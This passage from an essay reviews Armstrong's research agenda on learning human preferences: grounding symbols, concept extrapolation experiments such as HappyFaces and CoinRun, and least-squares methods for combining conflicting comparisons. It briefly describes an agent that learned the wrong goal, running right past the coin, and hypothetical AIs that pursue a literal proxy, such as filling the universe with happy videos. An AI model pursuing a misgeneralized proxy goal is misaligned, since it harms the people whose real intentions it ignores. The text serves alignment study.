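| A very intelligent trickster interferes | Fails | Probably fails | Still matches |
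| Every possible situation | Fails | Fails | Fails in some |

In the laboratory, the current and the temperature rise and fall together, so we can take the thermostat to measure either one. Elsewhere they can change independently, and the thermostat's inner variable keeps matching the current. Armstrong therefore concludes that the thermostat measures current rather than temperature. A person's bare feeling of being hot is a poor guide to the temperature almost everywhere, because fever, anger or a recent walk in the cold can change that feeling.

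In the greenhouse example, a heat-detecting camera catches more intruders than the door alarm does, and a human guard catches more than the camera. But an intruder who sprays the camera's lens and walks in through the door will set off only the alarm, and one disguised as a table may fool the guard but not the camera. So no inner variable is the best symbol in every situation, though Armstrong thinks we can still rank them by how likely we are to meet the situations in which each one works.

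"Rich" raises the same problem as the thermostat. In ordinary life, a person's bank balance, what she can buy and how others treat her tend to rise together, so her inner variable for "rich" predicts all three. Armstrong's example is a neural network trained on pictures of black cats and white dogs. Its output is equally a symbol for "cat" and for "black", and he thinks the question of which one it really represents has no meaning until somebody shows the network a white cat. For "rich", a similar test might be hyperinflation, when she could have billions in banknotes and be unable to afford bread.

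### Variables that fit by design

Anyone free to choose the variables can pass this test by cheating. The guard, who occasionally looks into the greenhouse, will be wrong about whether somebody is inside if she sees a mannequin, breathes a gas that causes delusions, or overlooks an intruder disguised as a table. We could define an outer variable that equals "an intruder is present" except in those cases, where it equals whatever she mistakenly believes. Her inner sense that somebody is inside would predict this variable perfectly.

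The outer variable needn't have anything to do with greenhouses. Armstrong borrows an argument from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson about a waterfall, which passes through a vast number of states. Someone could list the states it was in whenever the guard believed in an intruder, and claim that her belief refers to the waterfall being in one of those states. The match would come entirely from how the list was made. Armstrong therefore penalizes complicated definitions and requires an outer variable to make sense without reference to the inner one. "An intruder is in the greenhouse" meets this requirement, but the list doesn't. Some choices remain open, such as whether a person who has seen only white swans has a symbol for swans or for white swans.

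One can also cheat in choosing the inner variable. A superintelligent AI with access to everything a person senses could calculate the room's temperature much more accurately than she could report it. The result depends only on her inner state, so it passes the test, but it isn't anything she thinks or feels. Similarly, an AI might find some function of her brain activity that predicted her net worth to the dollar, though that function would play no role in her wish to be rich.

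Armstrong proposes picking the inner variable by studying how people use the concept. To find the feeling of being hot, a researcher might look at which parts of the brain respond to the question "are you feeling hot?" and which correspond to the answer "yes", and combine this with everything else people know about feeling hot. Some cases remain unclear even then, such as when someone has an accurate gut instinct about whom to trust but barely uses it when she consciously decides. The instinct could be her concept of trustworthiness or just one input to it. Checking which variable correlates best with actual trustworthiness won't settle this, because she may barely use the more accurate one.

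Armstrong accepts that his method can check whether two already defined variables match, but that it fails if we use the correlation itself to search for better ones. This seriously limits the agenda, because an AI that has to read preferences out of a brain needs candidate variables before it can test any.

### What goes with a concept

Armstrong can tolerate some vagueness, since most partial preferences concern ordinary life. He relies on a concept's "web of connotations", the other concepts that normally accompany it in human experience. Being rich usually goes with owning a home, not worrying about bills and getting respect. As long as these stay together, an AI that takes "rich" to mean any one of them will do roughly the right thing.

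Something can easily have some of the connotations of "natural" and lack others, which matters to someone who prefers natural food. Everybody can tell that an oak tree and lice are natural and that an aircraft carrier and a window are not. Three identical cows are harder to classify if genetic engineers made one, farmers produced another by selective breeding, and natural selection produced the third. Most people would call the third cow natural and the first unnatural, and would hesitate over the second. They might also hesitate over the third if they learned that humans had planned the selection or caused it as a side effect of something else. Armstrong doubts that any good definition covers all such cases.

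This is why the agenda falls back on the connotations of "natural", such as healthy and non-polluting. How much these help depends on why the person cares. If she objects to particular laboratory techniques, she may accept a cow that farmers bred to have the same genes, but if she distrusts any deliberate redesign of living things, she will find the bred cow no better. The connotations alone aren't enough to tell which reason she has, though Armstrong suggests that her meta-preferences might be.

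We can extend a concept beyond the cases where people learned it either by distilling it into a single principle or by preserving as much of its web of connotations as possible. For example, a good person is usually kind, loyal, truthful and considerate, but a distilled "good" might mean only doing whatever most benefits everyone in total. In ordinary life, people who are good in one sense are mostly good in the other. Armstrong asks whether we would leave an aging relative with a good AI. An AI that preserved the web would look after the relative as a good human would, while one that followed the distilled principle might kill the relative if that benefited everyone else more. Armstrong finds the broad version safer because it keeps our expectations about good people, including ones we never thought to write down, but this also makes it much harder to build.

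One reader worried that this favors the human point of view, since a mobile phone might make an excellent chair for a two-legged creature the size of a hamster. Armstrong replied that this was deliberate, because he is trying to work out human values. The reply works as long as the aim is to satisfy people, but it leaves open how an AI whose concepts differ greatly from ours would represent the result.

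### A purple cube

*Full toy model for preference learning* applies the idea of connotations to a robot that sorts objects in a room. The robot knows only blue eggs, which Armstrong calls bleggs, and red cubes, which he calls rubes, and it prefers each kind to be in its own bin. Then purple cubes and purple eggs arrive.

Armstrong sees three obvious ways to extend the robot's preferences:

| Extension | What happens to a purple cube | Difficulty or consequence |
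|---|---|---|
| Ignore purple objects | It counts for nothing | Needs a sharp line between a slightly purple red cube and a slightly red purple one |
| Count by degree | It belongs with the red cubes but earns a smaller reward | Works for any object that is partly a rube |
| Use the room's two spare bins | It goes in the bin next to the red cubes | Turns a sorting task with two categories into one with four |

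All three fit everything the robot preferred before. Armstrong says the choice will depend on how a machine learning system extends concepts, on defaults the designers set, or on the robot's meta-preferences. For example, a robot with a strong preference for simple categories would have a reason to ignore purple objects.

A purple icosahedron, a solid with twenty triangular faces, is harder to classify. It is nearly round, like an egg, but has flat faces and sharp edges, like a cube. The robot's strongest connotation for both categories is color, which doesn't help because purple is exactly between red and blue. The next strongest is the sharpness of the edges, perhaps because the robot has sensitive fingers, so it treats the icosahedron as closer to a red cube. Armstrong points out that this result depends purely on how this robot grounds its symbols, and that another robot could see the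 object as closer to a blue egg.

This is harmless for the robot, since little depends on where an icosahedron goes. It matters far more in the case Wei Dai raised against the agenda, where Dai had no way to tell which physical systems are having good experiences. Dai said that people seem to approach such questions by doing philosophy, so if we better understood what we do when we philosophize, we might be able to program or teach an AI to do it. In reply, Armstrong left the problem to symbol grounding, and especially to the web of connotations.

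The web does not seem to be enough. Conscious experience normally goes with having a brain, flinching from injury and talking about one's feelings. A machine that talks about its feelings but has no brain fits only part of that web, just as the icosahedron fits only part of the robot's. If we let the strongest connotation decide, different people would get different answers to a question that most of them think has a correct one. The prediction test doesn't help either, because to check that an inner variable predicts which systems have good experiences, we would already have to know which ones do. The reply therefore doesn't answer Dai's objection, at least for concepts whose correct application nobody can observe.

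### Why access to the brain is not enough

In 2020 Armstrong argued that even a full map of the brain wouldn't get around the theorem about planners and rewards, although the theorem concerns behavior. He distinguished three things we might know about an agent: what it does in every situation, the algorithm that produces this behavior, and the algorithm with a meaningful label on each part. Many algorithms produce the same behavior, and many sets of labels fit the same algorithm.

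Suppose we draw an agent as a diagram in which observations feed two modules, "beliefs" and "preferences", and both feed an "action selector". If we erase the labels, nothing in the diagram stops us from swapping "beliefs" and "preferences" when we put them back. We could also redraw the boundaries so that beliefs and preferences are just two wires that pass information along, and the action selector includes everything else. This version is simpler to describe because we have to specify less about where one module ends and another begins. It is the internal counterpart of the goalless planner, which produces the person's behavior whatever reward it receives.

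A reader objected that dividing a system into sensible parts usually makes it easier to describe. For example, when hockey teams switch ends for the second period, everyone starts skating the other way, and anyone who knows which goal each team wants to score in can explain this in one sentence. Armstrong answered that people have a built-in theory of mind, which makes this division natural for them, and that it may not be simple for a machine without one. He thought the question was worth investigating empirically. The reader is probably right that a good predictor will contain something like preferences, but the parts that best simplify prediction may not be the ones we would call preferences. A smoker's craving and her considered wishes both help predict what she does, and predicting her behavior doesn't require treating them differently.

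To choose between labelings, Armstrong adds assumptions about what the labels mean. One is that preferences change more slowly than beliefs. If we swapped the labels, the module called "preferences" would change with every new observation, breaking this rule. Other assumptions might be that anger often comes with a red face and shouting, or that sudden changes in preference often come with personal crises. Each assumption excludes some labelings. People have to supply these assumptions because access to the algorithm alone doesn't provide them.

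The practical issue is how many assumptions we need. *Learning human preferences* (Armstrong, 2020) describes an optimistic and a pessimistic scenario. In the optimistic one, we label a few examples, such as a case of the anchoring bias, and the machine works out roughly what we mean by a bias, a belief and a preference. It can then interpret psychology papers, Wikipedia and novels, and learn much more from them.

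To show how a small key could unlock a lot of information, Armstrong (2020), in *Syntax, semantics, and symbol grounding, simplified*, imagines a detailed encyclopedia in Linear A, a Minoan script that nobody can read. It is useless until we find a short text in both Linear A and English, which gives us a full encyclopedia of the world. The short text is enough because the encyclopedia's writer described the same world that English speakers describe. If a random process had generated the encyclopedia, the key that made sense of it would have to contain nearly all the information itself.

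In the pessimistic scenario, preferences and biases share so much of the brain's machinery that a few examples can't separate them. Moral feelings about purity, for instance, reuse part of the emotion of disgust. Armstrong also argues that the anchoring bias is formally closer to a preference, such as a taste for some food, than to racial bias or hindsight bias. If so, "bias" isn't a natural category, and a machine that learned it from a few examples would go wrong on unlabeled cases. Greater intelligence wouldn't fix this, just as it wouldn't let an image classifier work out which of two labels its designers meant.

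Reading more wouldn't necessarily help here. Armstrong's example is a quotation, credited to Herodotus, that ranks civil strife as far worse than a united war and war as worse than peace. A sensible reader doesn't take this as an exact ranking, but wonders whether the quotation is genuine, what Herodotus had lived through and how war has changed since. To do this, she must already know what preferences and beliefs are. A machine that didn't know might learn from the quotation only that somebody once wrote it.

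This looks less worrying now than it did in 2020. A current language model can easily explain why nobody should take the quotation literally. That supports the optimistic scenario for ordinary cases, but it is weaker evidence about cases where people disagree on what is a preference and what is a bias.

A commenter on the two scenarios suggested comparing what people do with what they approve of. For example, people discount the future more in their actions than in their stated views. If a person has the same beliefs and preferences when she acts as when she judges, any difference must come from bias. Armstrong called the suggestion useful, and it could reduce the number of assumptions needed. However, the comparison depends on beliefs and preferences staying the same, and it can't detect a bias that affects actions and approval equally.

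Using prediction to ground preferences has a further difficulty. The Linear A essay describes a person who feels fear and disgust together only when she is cold. An observer who wrongly thinks she has a single feeling called "cold" can use it to predict the temperature correctly, and will find the symbol well grounded even though she has no such symbol. The mistake doesn't affect the temperature predictions, but an AI trying to relieve the feeling would turn up the heating even if something else had frightened and disgusted her.

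### Concepts that split

Armstrong's later work concentrated on this kind of failure, in which two things that always went together no longer do. He uses "model splintering" for the breakdown of the concepts behind a goal, and "concept extrapolation" for extending the goal sensibly past that breakdown. He worked on concept extrapolation at a company called Aligned AI, and said on the AXRP podcast that he saw it as the very center of alignment.

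Sometimes an old concept has one clear successor, as when a car in a new color is still a car. Others have more than one. The everyday idea of temperature has at least two successors, the physicist's quantity and the feeling of being hot. Armstrong's favorite moral example is the path from "all men are created equal" to votes for women, which he considers a successful extension of the idea even though it contradicts the original intent. He had a mathematical formulation that compares probability distributions over old and new features, much as a physicist might compare the ideal gas laws with a model of moving atoms. It is so general that he could easily construct toy cases in which extrapolation succeeds and others in which it fails, so he expected to learn more from experiments.

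He also hoped that concept extrapolation would partly solve symbol grounding. Suppose an AI learns its goal from videos of happy people. The goal that best fits its training is to produce such videos, and the standard fear is that it will fill the universe with them. Armstrong told AXRP that an AI with a good model of the world should still find the intended meaning, actual people being happy, fairly easily, because it fits the videos far better than stock prices or the movements of Jupiter's moons do. He said he strongly believed this but hadn't proved it.

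The first experiments used images. In one task, each image showed two handwritten digits, one above the other, that were either both zeros or both ones. People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but a machine could use hundreds, since any curve in any digit is enough to tell a zero from a one. Armstrong concluded that new unlabeled data is needed to determine which features matter. If the new data includes many images with a zero above a one, the top and bottom digits are the features to separate, but other features become relevant if it includes images in which the left and right halves of a digit differ.

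Aligned AI turned this into a public benchmark called HappyFaces. Its labeled images show smiling faces with the word "HAPPY" written across them and unsmiling faces with the word "SAD". These labels don't show whether a program trained on them should recognize expressions or read words. The program also receives unlabeled images, some of which combine a smile with "SAD" or an unsmiling face with "HAPPY". It has to produce two classifiers, one for expressions and one for words, without being told which unlabeled images are mismatched. A person can then choose the intended classifier.

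The task gets harder as the mismatched images, or "cross types", become rarer. An existing method, DivDis, trains several classifiers on the same labels and penalizes them for sharing information on the unlabeled images. It works best when about half of those images are mismatched. If only a tenth are, the two correct classifiers agree on the other nine tenths, so the penalty pushes them away from the right answer. Aligned AI compared DivDis with its own unpublished methods. The best result was a score of 0.925 with 10% of the images mismatched, and an average of 0.903 over the range from 0% to 30%. A program that learned only to read the words would still score 0.75, because it would get the words right every time and the expressions right half the time.

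A commenter pointed out that this looks like an ordinary clustering problem. A program could sort the unlabeled images into four groups, match two of them to the labeled images, and find that there are just two sensible ways to assign the others. This description is fair, and it shows that the benchmark's design provides much of the answer. The designers chose two features and built a dataset in which only those two varied separately. Armstrong told AXRP that the number two was a human judgment about which features were important. Nobody can give an AI the corresponding number of features for "rich" in advance.

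### The coin at the end of the level

The company then tried a similar method on an agent that plays CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of each level and has to reach a coin while avoiding lava and monsters. Di Langosco, Koch and colleagues had used the game in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) to show how an agent can learn the wrong goal. The coin was always at the right-hand end during training, so "get the coin" and "go to the right" earned the same reward. When the coin was somewhere else, the trained agent kept going to the right and typically ignored it.

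Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained a standard agent in *CoinRun* on 100,000 levels with the coin at the right, then tested it on 50,000 levels with the coin in random places. They compared it with a baseline that just moved right, choosing at random between running, jumping and heading downward. The coin was on the way in many levels, so even the baseline collected it more than half the time.

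Their own agent used a proprietary program called ACE, short for Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation. After the usual training, the agent explored 50 of the new levels without receiving rewards, moving mostly to the right, and saved images from the first 50 time steps of each. ACE compared these images with the rewarded and unrewarded situations from training and produced two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for getting the coin. A "prudent" version then pursued the average of the two. The other version could show a person one picture for each candidate and have them choose the one that represented the real goal. The agent then trained for 100,000 further time steps on the new levels, using the chosen function as its only reward.

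| Agent | Extra information about the new levels | Levels in which it got the coin | Gain over the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, moves right | None | 55.50% | |
| Standard | None | 59.13% | 3.63 points |
| Prudent ACE | Unlabeled images | 65.42% | 9.92 points |
| ACE | Unlabeled images and one human choice | 71.70% | 16.20 points |

Armstrong and colleagues call this a more than fourfold improvement, which is true of the gain over the baseline. ACE got the coin in about 12.6 percentage points more levels than the standard agent, but still missed it in over a quarter of levels. They tested no agent that had learned from the true reward on the new levels, so we can't tell how many misses came from hard levels and how many from a flawed idea of the goal. Individual levels suggest that the goal had changed. In one, the standard agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the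 coin behind it, while the ACE agent turned back and collected it.

When designers know what might change, they can use a simpler fix and vary it during training. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with the coin anywhere in the last 20% of the level learned to collect it anywhere. ACE is meant for cases where nobody thought to vary the coin's position. But its single success in a game doesn't show how often it would find the right candidates elsewhere. The published description also doesn't explain how it arrived at these two candidates, because the program is proprietary.

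The most useful result for working out a person's preferences is that, once the machine had reduced the possibilities to two, a single choice between pictures raised its score by more than six points. An AI that noticed cases where income and respect diverge could likewise ask somebody which she had meant by "rich". That question would be very close to a one-step hypothetical, the brief question that Armstrong's agenda uses to draw out a preference.

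However, neither experiment involved finding a variable in a person's brain and working out what it referred to. The designers supplied the starting concept, as labels on images or as a reward for touching a coin, and the machine only had to extend it. The human choice was also easy because the designers already knew they wanted the coin. Someone who has never had to choose between income and respect may not know which she meant, and then her answer would partly create the preference the AI was asking about.

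## Turning conflicting comparisons into one scale

After collecting a person's comparisons and working out what each one refers to, we still have to combine them into one utility function, even where they conflict. Armstrong's agenda adds preferences up by weight. In July 2019, in the comments on *Toy model piece #1: partial preferences revisited*, he still called this the only reasonable method when no other information was available. By September he had found an example where it fails, which he published in *Toy model piece #5: combining partial preferences*. In the example, a person prefers A to B, A to C, B to C, B to D, and B to E, and each preference has weight 1. Armstrong leaves the letters abstract, but they could stand for five holidays.

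### Why adding up fails

Under plain addition, each comparison gives the better outcome half a point, takes half a point from the worse one and leaves the others unchanged. An outcome's total is therefore its wins minus its losses, divided by two. The last column shows the scores from the method Armstrong adopted instead.

| Outcome | Comparisons won | Comparisons lost | Plain addition | Least squares |
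|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2/3 |
| B | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 2 | −1 | −2/3 |
| D | 0 | 1 | −1/2 | −1 |
| E | 0 | 1 | −1/2 | −1 |

Addition gives A and B the same score, although the person has compared them directly and prefers A. The scores are equal only because she happened to compare B with more outcomes. If she also preferred B to a sixth outcome, F, B's total would rise to 1.5 and exceed A's, even though she had expressed no new preference about A.

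We could ask her to compare A with D and E. Two more wins would raise A's total to 2 and put it ahead again. But if she has never thought about A and D together, she may infer her answer from her preferences for A over B and B over D, in which case it adds nothing to what she has already told us. A ranking shouldn't depend on whether somebody asked her to state that inference.

Addition also puts A and C too far apart. With only her preferences for A over B and for B over C, they would be one point apart. Her preference for A over C doubles the gap to 2, but the other two already implied that preference, so it shouldn't make the gap larger. If anything, it should limit the gap, since its weight of 1 means she doesn't prefer A to C very strongly.

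### The least-squares rule

Armstrong's replacement treats each weight as a target for the distance between two scores. If a person prefers H to G with weight w, and neither appears in any other comparison, then U(H) − U(G) should equal w. When the targets conflict, the rule chooses the scores that miss them by the least in total, after squaring each miss and multiplying it by the comparison's weight:

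E(U) = Σ wᵢ × (wᵢ − [U(Hᵢ) − U(Gᵢ)])²

Here Hᵢ is the better outcome in comparison i, Gᵢ is the worse one, and the sum runs over all the comparisons. Armstrong calls E the energy, by analogy with physics, and defines the person's utility function as the U that minimizes it. This is a least-squares fit.

Only the gaps between scores matter, so we can set U(B) = 0. D and E each appear in one comparison, with B, and putting both at −1 meets those two targets exactly. That leaves A and C, whose scores we can call a and c. The three remaining errors are

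(1 − a)² + (1 + c)² + (1 − (a − c))²

for A over B, B over C, and A over C. At the minimum, a small change in either score makes no difference to the total, which gives two equations, 2a − c = 2 and a − 2c = 2. Their solution is a = 2/3 and c = −2/3, so the gap between A and C is 4/3.

The gap from A to C has to equal the gap from A to B plus the gap from B to C, but all three targets are 1. The rule divides this discrepancy of 1 equally among the three gaps, so the two short gaps each end up a third below their target and the long one a third above. Without her preference for A over C, the gap from A to C would be 2, and without the other two preferences it would be 1.

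The rule fixes both faults. It puts A above B, and a new preference for B over F would put F at −1 without moving anything else. It also reverses the order of C and D. Addition puts C last because C lost two comparisons, but one of those losses was to A, the best outcome, and only by a weight of 1, which is evidence that C isn't so bad.

A partial preference can also rank many outcomes at once, as in "the more people smile, the better the world is". Armstrong averages the squared errors within each partial preference before applying its weight, so that a preference about a thousand worlds doesn't outweigh all the others just because it contains more pairs. He also has to rescale such a preference for its weight to be meaningful. Whether to rescale by range or by variance is a separate problem.

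### The two jobs of a weight

Each weight appears twice in the formula, inside the brackets to set how far apart two scores should be and outside them to set how much it matters to get that distance right. Armstrong justifies this by arguing that a weak preference for H over G usually means both that H is only slightly better and that the person doesn't care much about the order. He accepts that in other kinds of agent, one could be true without the other.

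How certain someone is of a preference can differ from how much she cares about it. For example, she may be completely certain that $101 is better than $100 but barely care about the difference. Giving this preference a small weight reflects how little she cares, but it also makes the preference one of the easiest to overrule, even though it is probably one of her most reliable.

Using one number has a convenient consequence when two preferences directly oppose each other. Suppose a person prefers H to G with weight v for one reason and G to H with weight w for another. The best compromise is the weighted average of the two targets, v and −w:

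(v × v − w × w) / (v + w) = v − w

The smoker whose craving has weight 3 and whose health has weight 2 would therefore score smoking 1 point above quitting, the same result as adding the weights with opposite signs.

The two methods differ when the preferences agree. If she prefers one job to another with weight 3 and again with weight 1, addition puts the jobs 4 points apart. Least squares puts them 2.5 points apart, so the second preference reduces the gap. That makes sense if she answered the same question twice and was less enthusiastic the second time, but not if one preference is about the pay and the other about the commute, since two separate advantages should count for more than one.

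Armstrong's definition of a partial preference avoids this problem because a proper comparison changes only one thing. The first job pays well and is close to home, and the second pays badly and is far away. The pay comparison is then between the first job and an imaginary one that is equally close but pays badly, and the commute comparison is between that imaginary job and the second one. The two gaps add up, and least squares gives a total of 4. The same feelings therefore yield 2.5 or 4, depending on whether the reasons are recorded separately, and the formula can't detect a recording mistake.

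### Outcomes that no comparison connects

Adding the same number to every score leaves the gaps between scores unchanged, so the rule cannot determine the zero point. This is harmless, because a utility function with a different zero point recommends the same choices. In the example, the zero point is the only thing left undetermined. Armstrong calls two outcomes linked if a chain of comparisons connects them, regardless of each comparison's direction. Once we fix one score in a set of linked outcomes, the least-squares solution for that set is unique.

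If there is more than one linked group, all the scores in any group can be raised or lowered by the same amount without changing the total error. Suppose the person has told us only that she prefers A to C and B to D. The rule puts A one point above C and B one point above D, but it doesn't determine how A compares with B, or what score to give E, an option she has never mentioned. Armstrong's convention is to give every group the same average score. A and B then score 1/2, C and D score −1/2, and E scores 0. If the only available options were D and E, a machine following these scores would choose E without any evidence that she would like it.

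A commenter on the July post had already objected to an earlier form of this convention. Someone might prefer more social connection when everybody's basic needs are met, and prefer a good safety net if she were living in extreme poverty. The two preferences concern different worlds, so no comparison links them, and the good worlds get the same average as the bad ones. The middle column shows the absurd result when each preference has a weight of 1.

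| World | No link | With a linking comparison of weight 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Needs met, close friendships | 1/2 | 3/2 |
| Needs met, few friendships | −1/2 | 1/2 |
| Extreme poverty, good safety net | 1/2 | −1/2 |
| Extreme poverty, no safety net | −1/2 | −3/2 |

Armstrong answered by adding a third preference, that extreme poverty is worse than having one's needs met. The right-hand column does this by comparing the second world with the third. He also noted that these are only pieces of a person's total utility. When another commenter asked in September about the equal averages, he replied that nothing distinguished the groups without further information.

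The reply works if someone supplies the missing comparison, and in this case anybody would. But the result then depends heavily on that comparison. Because it is the only link between the groups, no other comparison conflicts with it, and the rule satisfies it exactly. With a weight of 1, moving from poverty to plenty counts for no more than gaining some friends. With a weight of 10, it counts for ten times as much, and no other comparison could show that either weight was wrong.

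Another problem with equal averages is that a world's score depends on how many worlds are in its group. Another commenter on the July post imagined one chain of four worlds, with D at the top, and another of three, with X at the bottom, Y in the middle and Z at the top. Under the September rule with weights of 1, D scores 1.5 and Z scores 1. Suppose we then notice two more versions of X, each slightly worse than the last because one atom is in a different place. If we count them as ordinary steps in the chain, Z rises to 2 and passes D.

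Armstrong replied that such trivial differences belong in a separate preference with a very low weight. That would preserve the order of D and Z under the July method but not under the September rule, where even the weakest comparison links the copies to the group, and each copy then lowers the group's average. Shifting the group to restore the average raises Z to 1.4 with two copies and to about 1.57 with four, again past D. So the ranking of two unrelated worlds depends on how many copies a third is divided into.

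### Separating the circular part

Statisticians already had this method, now known as HodgeRank, which Jiang, Lim and colleagues described in *Statistical Ranking and Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (2008). It ranks things such as films when each viewer has rated only a few. It treats each comparison as a flow along a line between two alternatives, and looks for scores whose differences come closest to the flows in total squared error. If each partial preference compares just one pair, Armstrong's rule is a special case. The main difference is that HodgeRank uses separate numbers for the size of a preference and its importance. In its basic version, importance is the number of people who made the comparison.

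They present their least-squares method as a generalization of the Borda count to data with missing comparisons. The Borda count is a voting rule that scores each candidate by how many rivals the voters rank below it. If a person compares every pair once with equal importance, least squares and plain addition give the same scores up to a constant factor. For A, B and C alone, addition gives 1, 0 and −1, and least squares gives 2/3, 0 and −2/3. Addition fails in Armstrong's example because nobody compared A with D or E. Such gaps are normal. In the data Netflix released for its competition to predict users' ratings, 99% of the possible ratings were missing, and one person's comparisons between possible worlds would be far sparser.

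HodgeRank also splits the comparisons into a part that a single scale can express and a part that only goes around in circles. For the five comparisons, the split looks like this:

| Comparison | Target gap | Consistent part | Circular part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| B over C | 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| A over C | 1 | 4/3 | −1/3 |
| B over D | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B over E | 1 | 1 | 0 |

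The last column describes a small preference for A over B, B over C and C over A, each of strength 1/3. These preferences cancel at every outcome, so they give no reason to score any of the three above the others. The consistent and circular parts are also independent in the sense that their squares, which total 14/3 and 1/3, add up to the squared targets' total of 5. Measured this way, a single scale captures about 93% of what the person told us. Jiang and colleagues call the size of the leftover a "certificate of reliability" for the ranking, and argue that any ranking should come with one.

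At the other extreme, suppose somebody prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, all equally strongly. The gaps around a circle must add up to zero, but each target gap is 1, so the targets add up to 3. Least squares sets every gap to zero, so all three outcomes get the same score and the data is entirely circular. Armstrong's *Toy model piece #4* had already given equal utility to all members of a circle inside a single partial preference, such as the idea that Australian cities get nicer as one goes clockwise along the coast.

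A person who doesn't care which of the three she gets would also have three equal scores, but with no circular part. The person with circular preferences would regret every choice, since there is always another option she likes better. Armstrong defines the utility function by the scores alone, so both people get the same one, even though his procedure has to calculate the error on the way.

A circle doesn't have to be a mistake, either. Jiang and colleagues note that one person using several criteria can produce one, just as a group of voters can. Suppose the first of three jobs is best for pay and second for location, the second is best for interest and second for pay, and the third is best for location and second for interest. Someone who compares two jobs at a time and prefers the one that is better on two of the three criteria will prefer the first to the second, the second to the third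 and the third to the first. She could give the same answers every time, so asking again wouldn't remove the circle.

If the preferences in a circle differ in strength, least squares can reverse more of them than necessary. Suppose the preference for A over B has weight 2, while those for B over C and C over A have weight 1. Least squares puts A 0.6 points above C and C 0.6 points above B. This keeps the strong preference but reverses both weak ones, although the ranking A, B, C would have contradicted only one of them. Finding the ranking that contradicts the fewest comparisons, called the Kemeny ranking, is computationally intractable for large sets, and Jiang and colleagues offer least squares partly as a way around this. Computer tests are needed to show how much the extra reversals matter when there are many random or noisy comparisons.

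Squaring the errors is a choice too. Jiang and colleagues also consider adding up the sizes of the errors without squaring them, which makes the result less sensitive to one very wrong comparison. This rule gives no single answer for A, B and C in Armstrong's example. Any gap between A and C from 1 to 2 can achieve the lowest total error, and one of the tied solutions gives B and C the same value. Squaring gives a single answer by spreading the disagreement evenly, but nothing the person said implies that it should be spread that way.

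### Circles that local checks miss

Jiang and colleagues further split the circular part according to the length of the circles. If the inconsistencies are mainly in circles of three alternatives, the ranking is unreliable only between those ranked close together. For example, food lovers may disagree about the order of hamburgers, hot dogs and pizzas, and about the order of caviar, foie gras and truffles, while nearly all prefer the expensive group to the cheap one.

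Preferences can also form longer loops. Jiang and colleagues give an example with six alternatives in which every triangle of comparisons adds up correctly, yet the preferences run in a loop from the first through the sixth and back to the first. This can happen only when some comparisons are missing, because if a person has compared every pair and all the triangles are consistent, the whole set is consistent. Nobody compares every pair of possible worlds, so checking small groups of preferences for contradictions can't guarantee that they fit on one scale.

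The same thing can happen when outcomes vary continuously. Each point on a map can represent a combination of income and free time, with an arrow showing the direction a person would most like to move. The arrow is longer if she wants the move more. These arrows form a preference vector field. If they are the uphill slopes of some landscape, its height is her utility function. But if following the arrows can bring her back to where she started, no landscape fits, because she would have gone uphill all the way and returned to the same height. We can then find the landscape whose slopes come closest to the arrows, which is the least-squares rule again, and treat what remains as swirl.

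Checking whether the arrows rotate around each point, the continuous version of checking triangles, can miss swirl on a map with a hole in it. On a ramp that winds up around the central pillar of a parking garage, every small patch is an ordinary slope, but anyone who walks up it once around the pillar ends up a floor higher, so a flat map of the ramp can't assign one height to each point. The field with components −y/(x² + y²) and x/(x² + y²) behaves this way around the origin, where it is undefined. It has no rotation at any other point, yet each counterclockwise lap gains 2π.

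A person's preferences could have holes of this kind wherever the map includes situations that can't exist or that she can't judge. The least-squares fit would still separate out the part that a utility function can express, but someone who checked only for local swirl would wrongly conclude that a utility function described her preferences perfectly. In practice, we would also know only a few of the arrows, and there are many ways to fill in the rest.

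Whether we should remove the swirl depends on what the points represent. Somebody who likes to spend summers by the sea and winters in the mountains will have circular arrows on a map of places, and her preferences are reasonable. If each point is a whole history of the world, her yearly routine is a single point that she ranks highly, and a circle among histories is a real conflict. Armstrong's utility functions rank histories, so he has good reason to remove circles, but people find it much easier to give opinions about places than about histories.

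### Earlier work on "other things equal"

Computer scientists built utility functions from similar comparisons long before Armstrong, calling them ceteris paribus ("other things equal") preferences. *Utility Functions for Ceteris Paribus Preferences* (McGeachie and Doyle, 2002) describes each option by a list of yes-or-no features. In its example, a student prefers programming tutors with an A in software engineering, other things equal. This preference ranks two tutors who differ only in that grade, but not two who also differ in whether they can work on Tuesdays. The program draws an arrow from the better to the worse option in every pair that a preference covers. An option's score can then be the number of arrows on the longest path leading down from it.

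An option that no statement mentions has no arrows, so this rule gives it the lowest score. Another of their rules gives it the highest, and both are consistent with everything the person said. Armstrong's equal averages would put it in the middle. The number of arrows can grow exponentially with the number of features. To reduce the work, McGeachie and Doyle's *Efficient Utility Functions for Ceteris Paribus Preferences* (2002) splits the features into groups that contribute independently, scores each group and adds the scores with suitable multipliers.

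This work takes for granted much of what Armstrong finds difficult. The features are given in advance, so there are no symbols to ground. The statements have no strengths, and the whole set has to be consistent, since a circle of arrows means that the input contradicts itself. Removing the faulty comparisons would be a natural way to resolve a conflict, but Ha and Haddawy (1999), in *A Hybrid Approach to Reasoning with Partially Elicited Preference Models*, call it an open question how to identify them. Least squares avoids the question by adjusting every comparison in a circle, the weaker ones more than the stronger. If only one of them was a mistake, the correct ones are still adjusted too.

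## Putting different preferences on a common scale

Armstrong's agenda gives each group of similar preferences its own score for every world and then adds the scores. But scores from different groups have no common unit. If a function U represents a woman's taste in music, so does aU + b, for any positive number a and any number b, because it ranks all worlds and all gambles in the same order. Multiplying her music scores by a hundred changes nothing when we use them alone, but it makes music count for a hundred times as much when we add them to her health scores.

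Her weights can't solve this. If music has weight 1 and health has weight 2, health should count for twice as much, but that means nothing until we know how large one unit of each is. Normalization rescales the functions to a common unit before anyone applies the weights. Economists have the same problem when they compare different people's utilities, and so do philosophers who are unsure which moral theory is right.

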